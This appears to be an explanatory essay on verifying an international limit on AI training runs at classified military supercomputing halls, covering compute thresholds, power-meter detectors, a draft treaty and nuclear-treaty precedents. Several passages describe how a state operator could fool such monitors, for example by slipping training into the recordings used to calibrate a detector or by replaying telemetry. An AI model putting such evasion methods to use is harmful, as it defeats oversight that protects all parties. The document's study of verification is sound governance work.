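# Telling classified supercomputing apart from frontier AI training on monitored chips

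## What has to be told apart, and what has to stay secret

In arms control, verification means checking whether another state keeps its promises. Some researchers and officials want to extend it to artificial intelligence through an international agreement that limits the size of AI training runs. The natural thing to monitor is the hardware, because large training runs need thousands of accelerators, chips that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. These are usually data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Defence ministries also own accelerators, and use some of them for work unrelated to AI, such as simulating nuclear weapons. Exempting those machines would leave an obvious place to cheat, but covering them would bring foreign inspectors to some of a state's most secret buildings.

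Suppose a state has declared a hall of 20,000 accelerators at a defence site. The official in charge says the machine simulates how warheads age. An inspector may stand outside the hall, and perhaps clamp a meter to the power cable, but may not see the code, the screens or the results. Could she confirm that the chips are not training a large AI model?

Here, the operator is the state that runs the hall, and the monitor is the foreign or international party that checks on it. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier", terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security. That paper also distinguishes checking declared machines from searching for undeclared ones. Finding a hall that the monitor doesn't know about is mostly a job for intelligence agencies.

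### What the chips might be doing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the model's layers to get predictions (the forward pass). A formula then measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which are numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, the optimizer, the rule for making corrections, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and the next step begins with a new batch.

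Thousands of chips can share one training run by splitting each batch among groups of chips. The groups must then combine their gradients before the update, or their copies of the model would diverge. The whole machine therefore alternates between intense computation and a quieter period of communication, and at every step it waits for its slowest GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about a second.

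The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model, this is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than that (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

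Analysts add up stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and real training runs often reach about half of the theoretical maximum, according to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, if the hall's 20,000 chips are H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. The hall is not large by commercial standards, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as typical for frontier developers.

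Inference runs a finished model without changing its parameters. It uses only forward passes, which take about 2 × N operations per token for a model with N parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguish inference from training by its lack of a backward pass and a parameter update. Users' requests also start and finish at different times, so the activity of a chip serving them doesn't repeat at regular intervals.

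A physics simulation solves equations numerically, for example to model an imploding warhead or the weather. In the common grid-based kind, the program divides space into cells and stores a few quantities for each one, such as density, pressure, temperature and velocity. At each small step of time, it computes a cell's new values from its old ones and those of its neighbours. In many methods a pressure wave must not cross more than about one cell per step, so the time step Δt can be no longer than about Δx / c, where Δx is the cell width and c is the wave speed. Halving the cell width in three dimensions therefore requires eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, or sixteen times the work, which is one reason physicists can use all the computing power of almost any machine. Each chip holds a block of the grid and, after each step, exchanges the values along its edges with the chips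 that hold the adjoining blocks. Simulations and training programs both periodically save checkpoints, copies of their state on disk, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.

Classified simulations and frontier training runs are similar in that both repeatedly compute and exchange data across thousands of chips for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, and that other workloads with a similar cycle trigger it. A simulation that advances in time steps could plausibly be one of them.

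Signal processing extracts information from streams of measurements such as radar echoes, sonar and intercepted radio. Its main operations are the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and correlation, which searches a signal for a known pattern. Live data arrive only as fast as the antennas collect them, but an agency can also process archived data in bulk, as fast as its chips allow.

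The same hardware can run all of these jobs because each one repeats simple arithmetic over enormous arrays of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes modern GPUs as optimised for the matrix-heavy operations of both deep learning and scientific computing. But the jobs differ in how many bits they need per number and in which chips need to exchange data.

### Three questions in one

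Asking whether a computing hall is doing AI combines three questions: whether the work is AI, whether the chips are training a model or only running one, and whether the computation is large enough to matter. A weapons laboratory may well train small networks of its own or run a language model for its staff, so finding AI work there is only weak evidence of frontier training.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses the current a single GPU draws to decide first whether the work is AI, then whether it is training or inference. On recordings in which nobody had disguised the work, it separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using language models that were not in its training data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) instead looks for an upper limit on how much hidden computation could be consistent with a power record.

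A hall's size alone can sometimes rule out a violation. A hall of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than six years for 10²⁶ FLOP, so the monitor could reasonably leave it alone unless several such halls were working on the same run. For a larger hall, the monitor can show that enough of the chip-hours went to other work that too few remain for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. At the same speed as before, the 20,000 chips could do about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A monitor who could verify that 70% of their hours went to other work would rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within that year, without knowing anything about the remaining 30%. But the unverified hours add up from year to year, so a state willing to wait could spread a run over two years.

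### What the operator has to hide

Code, inputs and results are the obvious secrets. A weapons code contains what a state has learnt about how its warheads work, the inputs describe a particular design, and the results predict how that design would perform. A signals intelligence agency's inputs alone would reveal whom it listens to. AI code is almost as sensitive. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures where states need verification, it would be about as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

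The timing and intensity of computing are less obviously sensitive, but they can reveal secrets even if the monitor learns only how heavily the hall's chips are used each hour. Three months at full load followed by a lull might mark the end of a design study. A surge on a holiday weekend might follow a failed test or, in a hall used for signals intelligence, a crisis that the state would rather not admit to watching. Combined with satellite pictures of a test site, a year of such readings could reveal much of a weapons programme's schedule. It is hard to say how much a rival could infer, but the operator will assume the worst. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is sharpest where even a site's location or computing capacity could leak strategic information. States sometimes accept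 such a loss. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

How much a meter reveals depends largely on how fast it samples. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, and they note that attackers have used similar physical traces to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. A weapons laboratory has good reason to fear that such traces could expose its own codes. A slow meter should reveal much less about the code, and Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second. But even a very slow meter shows when the hall was busy, which the operator also wanted to hide.

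### The opponent

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine that the cheats are the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. A defence site fits this description well. The state owns the machine, controls its software, vets everyone who works there, and wants to get the forbidden model without being caught.

What the machine reports about itself is then worth little. Telemetry, the readings of a chip's own power, temperature and utilisation, passes through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could invent the readings or replay them from a permitted job. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, divides control accordingly: the operator has the software on the GPU, the monitor owns the current probe, and the operator cannot touch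 it. (Whether a weapons laboratory would let a foreign probe through the door is another matter.)

Inconvenience won't deter such a state either. Scher and Thiergart think it could easily tolerate training 20% more slowly to make the work look like inference. They would like checks that make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. In small experiments, the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' power meter raised the computation needed by 93 to 267%, which is substantial but far less than a hundredfold.

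Staff might talk, and Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews among their layers of verification. They say that these depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Weapons laboratories routinely select for loyalty and limit what each person knows, so whistleblowers and interviews probably help less there than at a company.

The operator may in turn suspect that the monitoring is a cover for spying. Baker and colleagues borrow two precautions from nuclear inspections. Inspectors read the instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner may open a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

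### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor can miss a training run or wrongly accuse a permitted programme. If it misses a run, the cheating state gets its model while the others hold back, each believing that everyone else does the same. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the machines or partial penalties. These steps take time and money at a commercial data centre, but at a weapons hall most of them also reveal secrets, and an innocent operator who refuses them will look guilty. A few false alarms could give an innocent state a decent reason to leave the agreement. A guilty one might provoke false alarms on purpose until the monitor stopped reacting to them.

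Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when readings are frequent. Kimpson and colleagues first set their detector to a 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute stretches. A day has 288 of these, so one meter would raise about three false alarms daily. By judging a whole day's readings together, they lower the rate to 0.1%, or one false alarm in nearly three years for a single hall and one every ten days across a hundred halls. These figures come from synthetic power traces in which the legitimate workload is mostly AI inference. The rate could be much higher for a hall full of warhead simulations.

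Kimpson shows how a detector can miss training runs without anyone noticing. His detector learns from recordings of permitted work on one GPU and flags whatever looks different. When he left idling out of the recordings altogether, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. He calls this a loud failure, because the alarms at least show that something is wrong. When he left idling out of the recordings it learned from, but kept it in the separate recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It raised no alarms on permitted work either, so nothing showed that it had failed.

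An operator can make the detector miss hidden training by training a model while the monitor records the supposedly permitted work used to set the detection threshold. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of permitted work in these recordings was enough to stop the detector from catching one form of hidden training. An inspector in an open data centre could read the code during the recording, but in the defence hall she has to take the operator's word that the recorded work is a simulation.

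### Routes to an answer

A monitor could measure power use or network traffic from outside without examining the code, but would then have to infer what the computer is doing from those measurements.

The parties could instead restrict what the machine can do. Scher and Thiergart favor small groups of chips, 128 for instance, with fast links inside the group and links to everything else too slow for sharing gradients. An inspector can check the cabling without seeing any code. The slow links would also hinder legitimate work, and a simulation spread over thousands of chips might run much more slowly.

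The remaining route is to check the workload itself. The operator keeps a record of what ran, and the monitor has a sample of it rerun in a data centre that both sides trust and that releases only the verdict. In principle this reveals the most about what the chips did, but it requires the code to leave the operator's facility.

Baker and colleagues offer only a few options for non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could move the work to other chips, which would avoid the problem but be much slower. It could do the same task with neural networks, so that methods for checking AI work would apply, but a laboratory that has spent decades testing a physics code will be reluctant to replace it. It could open the work to inspection if the work isn't sensitive. The last two options are to design a verification protocol for the particular program, or to classify the work by type from its code, its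 data movements or the layout of the cluster. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists such classification as unsolved, both when it must not expose private information and when someone is trying to fool the classifier.

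## A draft agreement that covers military chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would limit AI training, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, and have since revised it. They want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would sign first, and other states could join later. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist today. They wrote the treaty for states that don't trust each other, so they had to decide how it would treat military computers.

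Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs need advance approval if they exceed 10²² FLOP. These limits are far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the old US reporting rule. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The drafters set the ban low to account for better algorithms. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year.

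Under Article V, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. The definition of an AI chip includes hardware designed for other purposes that could run AI effectively, and the drafters list "every supercomputer" among their examples of a covered cluster. A weapons laboratory's simulation machine is therefore covered even if it has never trained a neural network. For the 20,000-chip defence hall, the state would have to register the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and the links between them. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The parties would also try to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers.

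The monitoring methods listed in Article VII include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, the operator's declarations of its work, and reruns of that work. The technical body that coordinates the monitoring may also limit the speed of the links between chips, to separate training from inference, or the precision of the chips' arithmetic (the number of bits used for each number), to separate AI from other work. If the body decides that none of these measures gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must continuously confirm that they stay off.

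An earlier version of the article said only that monitoring would depend on how likely a site was to do AI work and how sensitive it was. The revised text adds that sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during inspections. In their commentary, the drafters acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of data centres that have nothing to do with AI. They reply that someone would still have to verify that these data centres are unrelated to AI, and leave the two governments and the technical body to work out how. They also worry that states could see unequal treatment as unfair, which could damage the agreement.

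The voting rules weaken these provisions. The United States and China are initially the only members of the Executive Council. Either can veto a decision of the technical body, and a short-notice "challenge" inspection needs the consent of both. The United States could therefore block an order to switch off its own weapons supercomputer, and China could refuse an inspection of one of its halls. The other side could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, the sabotage and military strikes that Article XII permits. But Article XII requires credible evidence of a violation, and an unexplained hall may not count as such evidence.

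The technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered, so Beijing can learn anything the body learns from a meter in an American data hall.

Even permitted AI work could expose classified information at a weapons laboratory. A physicist there might use results from classified code to train a neural network to imitate a slow part of a warhead simulation. If the run exceeds 10²² FLOP, which 20,000 H100s can perform in about eight minutes, the laboratory must give the technical body's staff access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run on site. The draft would require access to be supervised and logged and would forbid copying, but reviewers could still remember the classified information they read.

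### How much can stay unexplained

The drafters assume that a cheat trains in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), in which an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that it achieves half of that speed in practice. They call this realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, twice the rate for 16-bit training, and

time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second).

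An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting limit of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Larger halls take much less time. The table shows how long each hall takes at full use, with the share of a year's capacity in brackets.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
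|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.7 days (3.2%) | 117 days (32%) | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours (0.32%) | 11.7 days (3.2%) | 117 days (32%) |
| 20,000 | 14 hours (0.16%) | 5.8 days (1.6%) | 58 days (16%) |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours (0.03%) | 28 hours (0.32%) | 11.7 days (3.2%) |

The share in brackets is also the most computing that a monitor can leave unexplained in a year and still rule out a violation. With a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and a hall of 10,000 chips, the share is 0.32%, or the work of the whole hall for 28 hours or of 32 chips all year. A hall of that size may well have more than 32 chips idle or under repair on an ordinary day. With a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, the monitor could leave almost a third of the hall's work unexplained, so even a fairly crude method might be good enough.

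The share of hours the monitor must verify also depends on the number format. Verifying 70% of the 20,000-chip hall's hours is enough to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year if the cheat trains in 16-bit arithmetic, but the monitor has to verify 84% if the cheat can train in 8-bit. To enforce the draft's own ban, she would have to verify 99.84%.

She would also have to detect a training run quickly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's power-meter detector pools a day's readings to keep false alarms rare, but the 20,000-chip hall can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detection comes too late to serve as a warning if the state has already trained and copied the model.

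A government that wanted to protect its military halls could therefore reasonably argue for a higher threshold, because the same instruments would then be enough with far less intrusion. But the benefit might not last. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a state could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and a high threshold would depend heavily on that restriction working.

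### Beer, vaccines and warheads

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have asked why states manage to control some technologies and not others. In Daley's account of their argument, much depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's uses apart and how far the technology is integrated into legitimate work. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognise from outside. Biotechnology is much harder to control because a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

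Each problem makes the other worse. If the monitor can't tell permitted from forbidden work at a distance, she has to look more closely, and if the technology is part of other work, a closer look exposes that work too. Daley connects this with a similar argument by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, that access which reassures one side can also show it the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later war. He also recognises causes other than the physical technology. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

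Daley places frontier computing somewhere between silos and fermenters. A big training cluster is an industrial plant that needs a lot of power and cooling, but companies, intelligence analysts and the armed forces may all use the same cluster. A hall that simulates warheads is probably closer to the fermenter. Satellites can find the building but can't show which program is running, and the legitimate work inside is more secret than a brewery's.

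Negotiators could respond by monitoring such a hall like any other, inspecting it more lightly, exempting it, or keeping AI-capable chips out of it.

### Monitoring the halls, fully or lightly

The case for covering all chips is that those used to simulate warheads can quickly be switched to training AI models. The drafters also expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips unless both count them all. States have given up military secrets for verification before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights and provided the equipment needed to play the recordings.

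START I, however, limited those same missiles. A state would get a worse bargain at a weapons laboratory, where it would have to expose work on warheads to prove something about AI. Full coverage also needs a monitoring method that works. Without one, the switch-off rule applies, and a state that has stopped testing nuclear weapons loses the computer it uses to simulate them. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power agreeing to that, or not using its veto if it had agreed.

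Inspection can be lighter because the monitor only needs to know whether the hall has trained a large model, and doesn't need to know about the physics. The drafters cite the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned most land-based missiles of intermediate range. For thirteen years it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of designated former missile factories and to weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They didn't enter the sites or the vehicles. A monitor could similarly watch a defence hall's power line and network cables, and the operator could keep her out of the building.

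A missile has to leave through the gate on something the size of a lorry, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might have 100 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fit on a memory card. Perimeter checks would therefore have to detect the training while it was happening, using measurements made outside. The draft's offer of more automated monitoring in exchange for less physical access makes sense only if the automated methods are good, and the drafters don't claim that they are yet. They expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state that is afraid of being caught.

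Every state has a reason to call its largest halls sensitive, and the lighter rules for sensitive halls would probably soon draw complaints of unfairness. A country without nuclear weapons might have inspectors living at its commercial data centres, while the nuclear powers kept inspectors away from much bigger machines. The parties could reduce the resentment by capping the total capacity that each state may place under the lighter rules, which would also limit the damage if those rules failed.

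Daley describes how the two sides could come to abandon such a compromise. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear. To slow this cycle, he wants the inspected state to be able to check what the instruments collected, what the monitor kept and whom she told. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. The draft's requirement to pass everything to both governments would have to change first.

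### Leaving the halls out

States may have to exempt military computing to get any agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which was a valuable result, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. States that exempt military computing should expect some forbidden work to move there as well.

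Whether they could accept that depends on the threshold. If the ban started at 10²⁶ FLOP, each state could keep one hall of 1,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored at modest risk. At the draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same hall could complete a forbidden run in only 12 days. Only a hall of about 16 chips would then be safe to exempt, but the draft already leaves halls that small unmonitored, and they are of little use to a weapons laboratory.

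An exempt hall could also hide forbidden research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Even full coverage would miss experiments that small. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale. Researchers need bigger machines to find out which, and a large exempt hall could provide them.

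Nuclear safeguards already contain an exemption for military work. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, allows a state to take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. In practice this means fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards, and must agree with the agency on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. It must also keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no say over the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

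The rule dates from the early 1970s, but no state had used it by 2025. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 under a similar clause in its own safeguards agreement. Australia, which plans to acquire such submarines with American and British help, followed in 2023. Both were still negotiating in 2025. China has objected to the Australian plan and argued that the agency's member states should settle the matter together.

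A chip exemption of this kind would protect military secrets well. The state would declare the number and type of chips in the hall and promise not to train large models on them, without disclosing what they compute. The monitor would gain much less than a nuclear inspector does. When reactor fuel comes back under safeguards, the inspector can, at least in principle, measure it and ask about anything missing. Chips that return after a year would be the same in number and condition whether or not they had spent 28 hours training a model, so inspecting them would not show whether the state had kept its promise.

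The IAEA also went half a century without a Paragraph 14 case, and now has two to settle, both about submarines that are years from service. Many military computers are already running, so states would claim a chip exemption the day the agreement took effect. Paragraph 14 shows that states will write an exemption into a treaty to protect military secrecy, but it offers little evidence that such an exemption can be kept narrow in practice.

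### Keeping the chips out

If AI-capable chips were excluded from secret sites, inspectors would only have to check whether such chips were present, which is easier than checking what they are doing. The drafters note that current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector could look for these when the operator installs a machine, and return occasionally to check whether any chips have been replaced. She would learn what hardware the laboratory has, but almost nothing about its code or working hours.

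Scher and Thiergart list two rules for keeping AI data centres separate. One would keep them away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets. The other would keep non-AI computing out of AI data centres, partly because a power-hungry simulation in the same building would spoil any reading of the whole site's electricity use. They rate the second rule as highly feasible within one to two years. START I similarly banned keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. The draft AI agreement includes only a weak version of the second rule, in which the parties aim to avoid mixing AI and non-AI hardware. This is because data centres often mix the two today, and separating them might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

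Separation works if the AI chips share a site with the military work but aren't used for it. If the simulation itself runs on accelerators, the operator would have to move it to ordinary processors, which Baker and colleagues expect to be much slower, or to a new kind of chip that is good at physics and bad at AI. Even then, the supercomputer could remain a covered cluster, because the draft counts computing capacity and acknowledges that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A machine without a single GPU could still exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The laboratory would then have given up its fastest machine and still be subject to inspection. To avoid this, the negotiators would have to define which chips are too poor at AI to matter, and a weapons laboratory would have to be able to do its work on them.

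## Weapons-laboratory supercomputers and the precision of their arithmetic

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have relied on simulation since the United States stopped testing warheads in 1992. They now buy much the same chips as AI companies and have begun to use them for AI, although chips that are poor at AI might suit their simulations.

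### The machines

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the biggest classified machine that the laboratories have described in public. Livermore's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each combining a GPU with ordinary processor cores. The machine sits in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and runs simulations for the weapons programme. A sister machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*.

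An MI300A is about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic, so El Capitan is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s, more than twice the imagined hall of 20,000 chips. At the training speed assumed in the draft agreement, El Capitan could reach the agreement's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days.

In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the work only in outline, saying that El Capitan models weapons at high resolution and quantifies the uncertainty in their performance. Quantifying uncertainty usually means repeating a simulation many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the result changes. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports one example from the machine's launch, a simulation of a shock wave hitting a tin surface. It divided the metal into 139 billion cells and ran on 2,048 nodes of four chips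 each, or about 17 million cells per chip. The site also mentions simulations that take months, and a job that occupies thousands of chips for that long looks a lot like frontier training from the outside.

Livermore's public figures are slightly inconsistent. It lists 44,544 chips, but its total of 11,520 nodes, at four chips each, implies 46,080, or 1,536 more. The discrepancy probably has an innocent explanation, such as figures from different dates. But 1,536 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so a monitor enforcing the draft's ban could not ignore the discrepancy.

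Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, has a machine called Venado. Nvidia says that Venado was installed in 2024 and combines Grace Hopper chips, whose GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100, with chips that contain only CPUs. The laboratory's next classified machine, Mission, should start work in 2027. The laboratory says that Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, which has no GPUs. A companion machine, Vision, will serve basic science.

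The new Mission and Vision supercomputers both use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs Vera processors with Rubin GPUs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), the first part of Mission, called Starlight, will arrive later in 2026 as two racks of a standard Nvidia product with 72 GPUs per rack. AI companies buy the same racks. Starlight's 144 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days if they ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

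Other nuclear states publish less. France's atomic energy commission, which designs French warheads, has a machine with the same Grace Hopper chips as Venado. China releases almost nothing about the computers its weapons designers use.

### AI inside the laboratories

Even physicists who never use language models have a good use for neural networks, which can imitate a slow step of a simulation, such as calculating how a hot material absorbs radiation. A network used this way is called a surrogate. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Minos*, a study of how different programs use GPUs, that machine learning now supplements some scientific codes, including some for molecular dynamics.

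Surrogates are usually small. If the 6 × N × D rule for language models holds roughly for them too, training a surrogate with 100 million parameters on 10 billion examples would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. El Capitan could do that in under a second, and the total is less than a thousandth of the draft's 10²² FLOP limit for training without approval.

Language models are a bigger concern. Livermore Chamber's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*, a reprint of the laboratory's announcement, lists "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data" among the machine's future uses. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers from all three laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory wants Mission and Vision to run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, alongside simulations. An agent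 might set up a simulation, read the result and start another, so inference and physics would alternate on the same chips all day.

In 2026 the Pentagon was discussing whether to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Until then, the models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained on the secret data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon wanted to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures.

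Further training of this kind could easily fall under the draft agreement. Training a trillion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft bans further training but above the level at which it requires approval. The Pentagon would be unlikely to accept the review that comes with approval, since the training data might be surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

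A supplier can sometimes monitor how its models are used in a classified system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared staff involved, so that it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But OpenAI is an American company checking its own product with its customer's consent, and a foreign monitor would get neither the clearances nor the access.

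These machines can therefore no longer be called "non-AI" supercomputers, although many of their jobs involve no AI. El Capitan is mainly for simulation but will do some AI, and Los Alamos is buying Mission for both. A rule that separates simulation from AI has to apply to individual jobs or to the arithmetic units inside the chips.

### How many bits a number needs

The arithmetic units are a promising way to tell the two workloads apart because physics and AI need different precision. Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest give the fraction, which holds the digits. Neighbouring numbers lie closer together when there are more fraction bits.

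| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 1.0000000000000002 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.008 |
| FP8 (one of two common versions) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 |

BF16 has as many bits as FP16 but is less precise in exchange for a wider range of values, which suits training. Nvidia's Blackwell chips add 6-bit and 4-bit formats (Jarmusch, 2026). A 4-bit number can take only about 15 values, so software gives each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

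Simulations need many digits because they constantly subtract nearly equal numbers. Suppose two neighbouring cells have pressures of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 atmospheres. The difference pushes material from one cell towards the other. Near a million, FP64 numbers are about a ten-billionth apart, so the calculated difference is almost exact. FP32 numbers are 0.06 apart, which could make the difference wrong by about 6%. BF16 numbers are 4,096 apart, so the computer would store the same pressure for both cells and calculate no push between them.

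Errors also carry over from each time step to the next, and a long simulation has many steps. Physicists use FP32 or lower precision in parts of some codes, but each time they have to show that the answer still holds. For a weapons code, that means repeating comparisons with data from old nuclear tests, and nobody can run a new test to resolve any doubt.

Training can tolerate much less precise arithmetic. Each batch is a small random sample of the training text, so its gradients are noisy anyway, and rounding adds only a little more noise. Training programs usually still keep an FP32 copy of the parameters for the updates, because small updates can be lost in BF16. If a parameter is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001, for example, BF16 rounds the sum back to 1. But nearly all the operations are multiplications of large matrices, which can run in 16 or 8 bits.

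Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, are circuits built for these multiplications. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers in one instruction and uses each number it fetches several times. Short numbers also make the circuits smaller, since the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits and a BF16 number has 8, counting the leading 1 that the format leaves out, so the FP64 multiplier is very roughly forty times as large.

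The next table gives the manufacturers' peak speeds in trillions of operations a second. Venado's GPUs perform about like the H100.

| Chip | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, matrix units | FP16/BF16, matrix units | FP8, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
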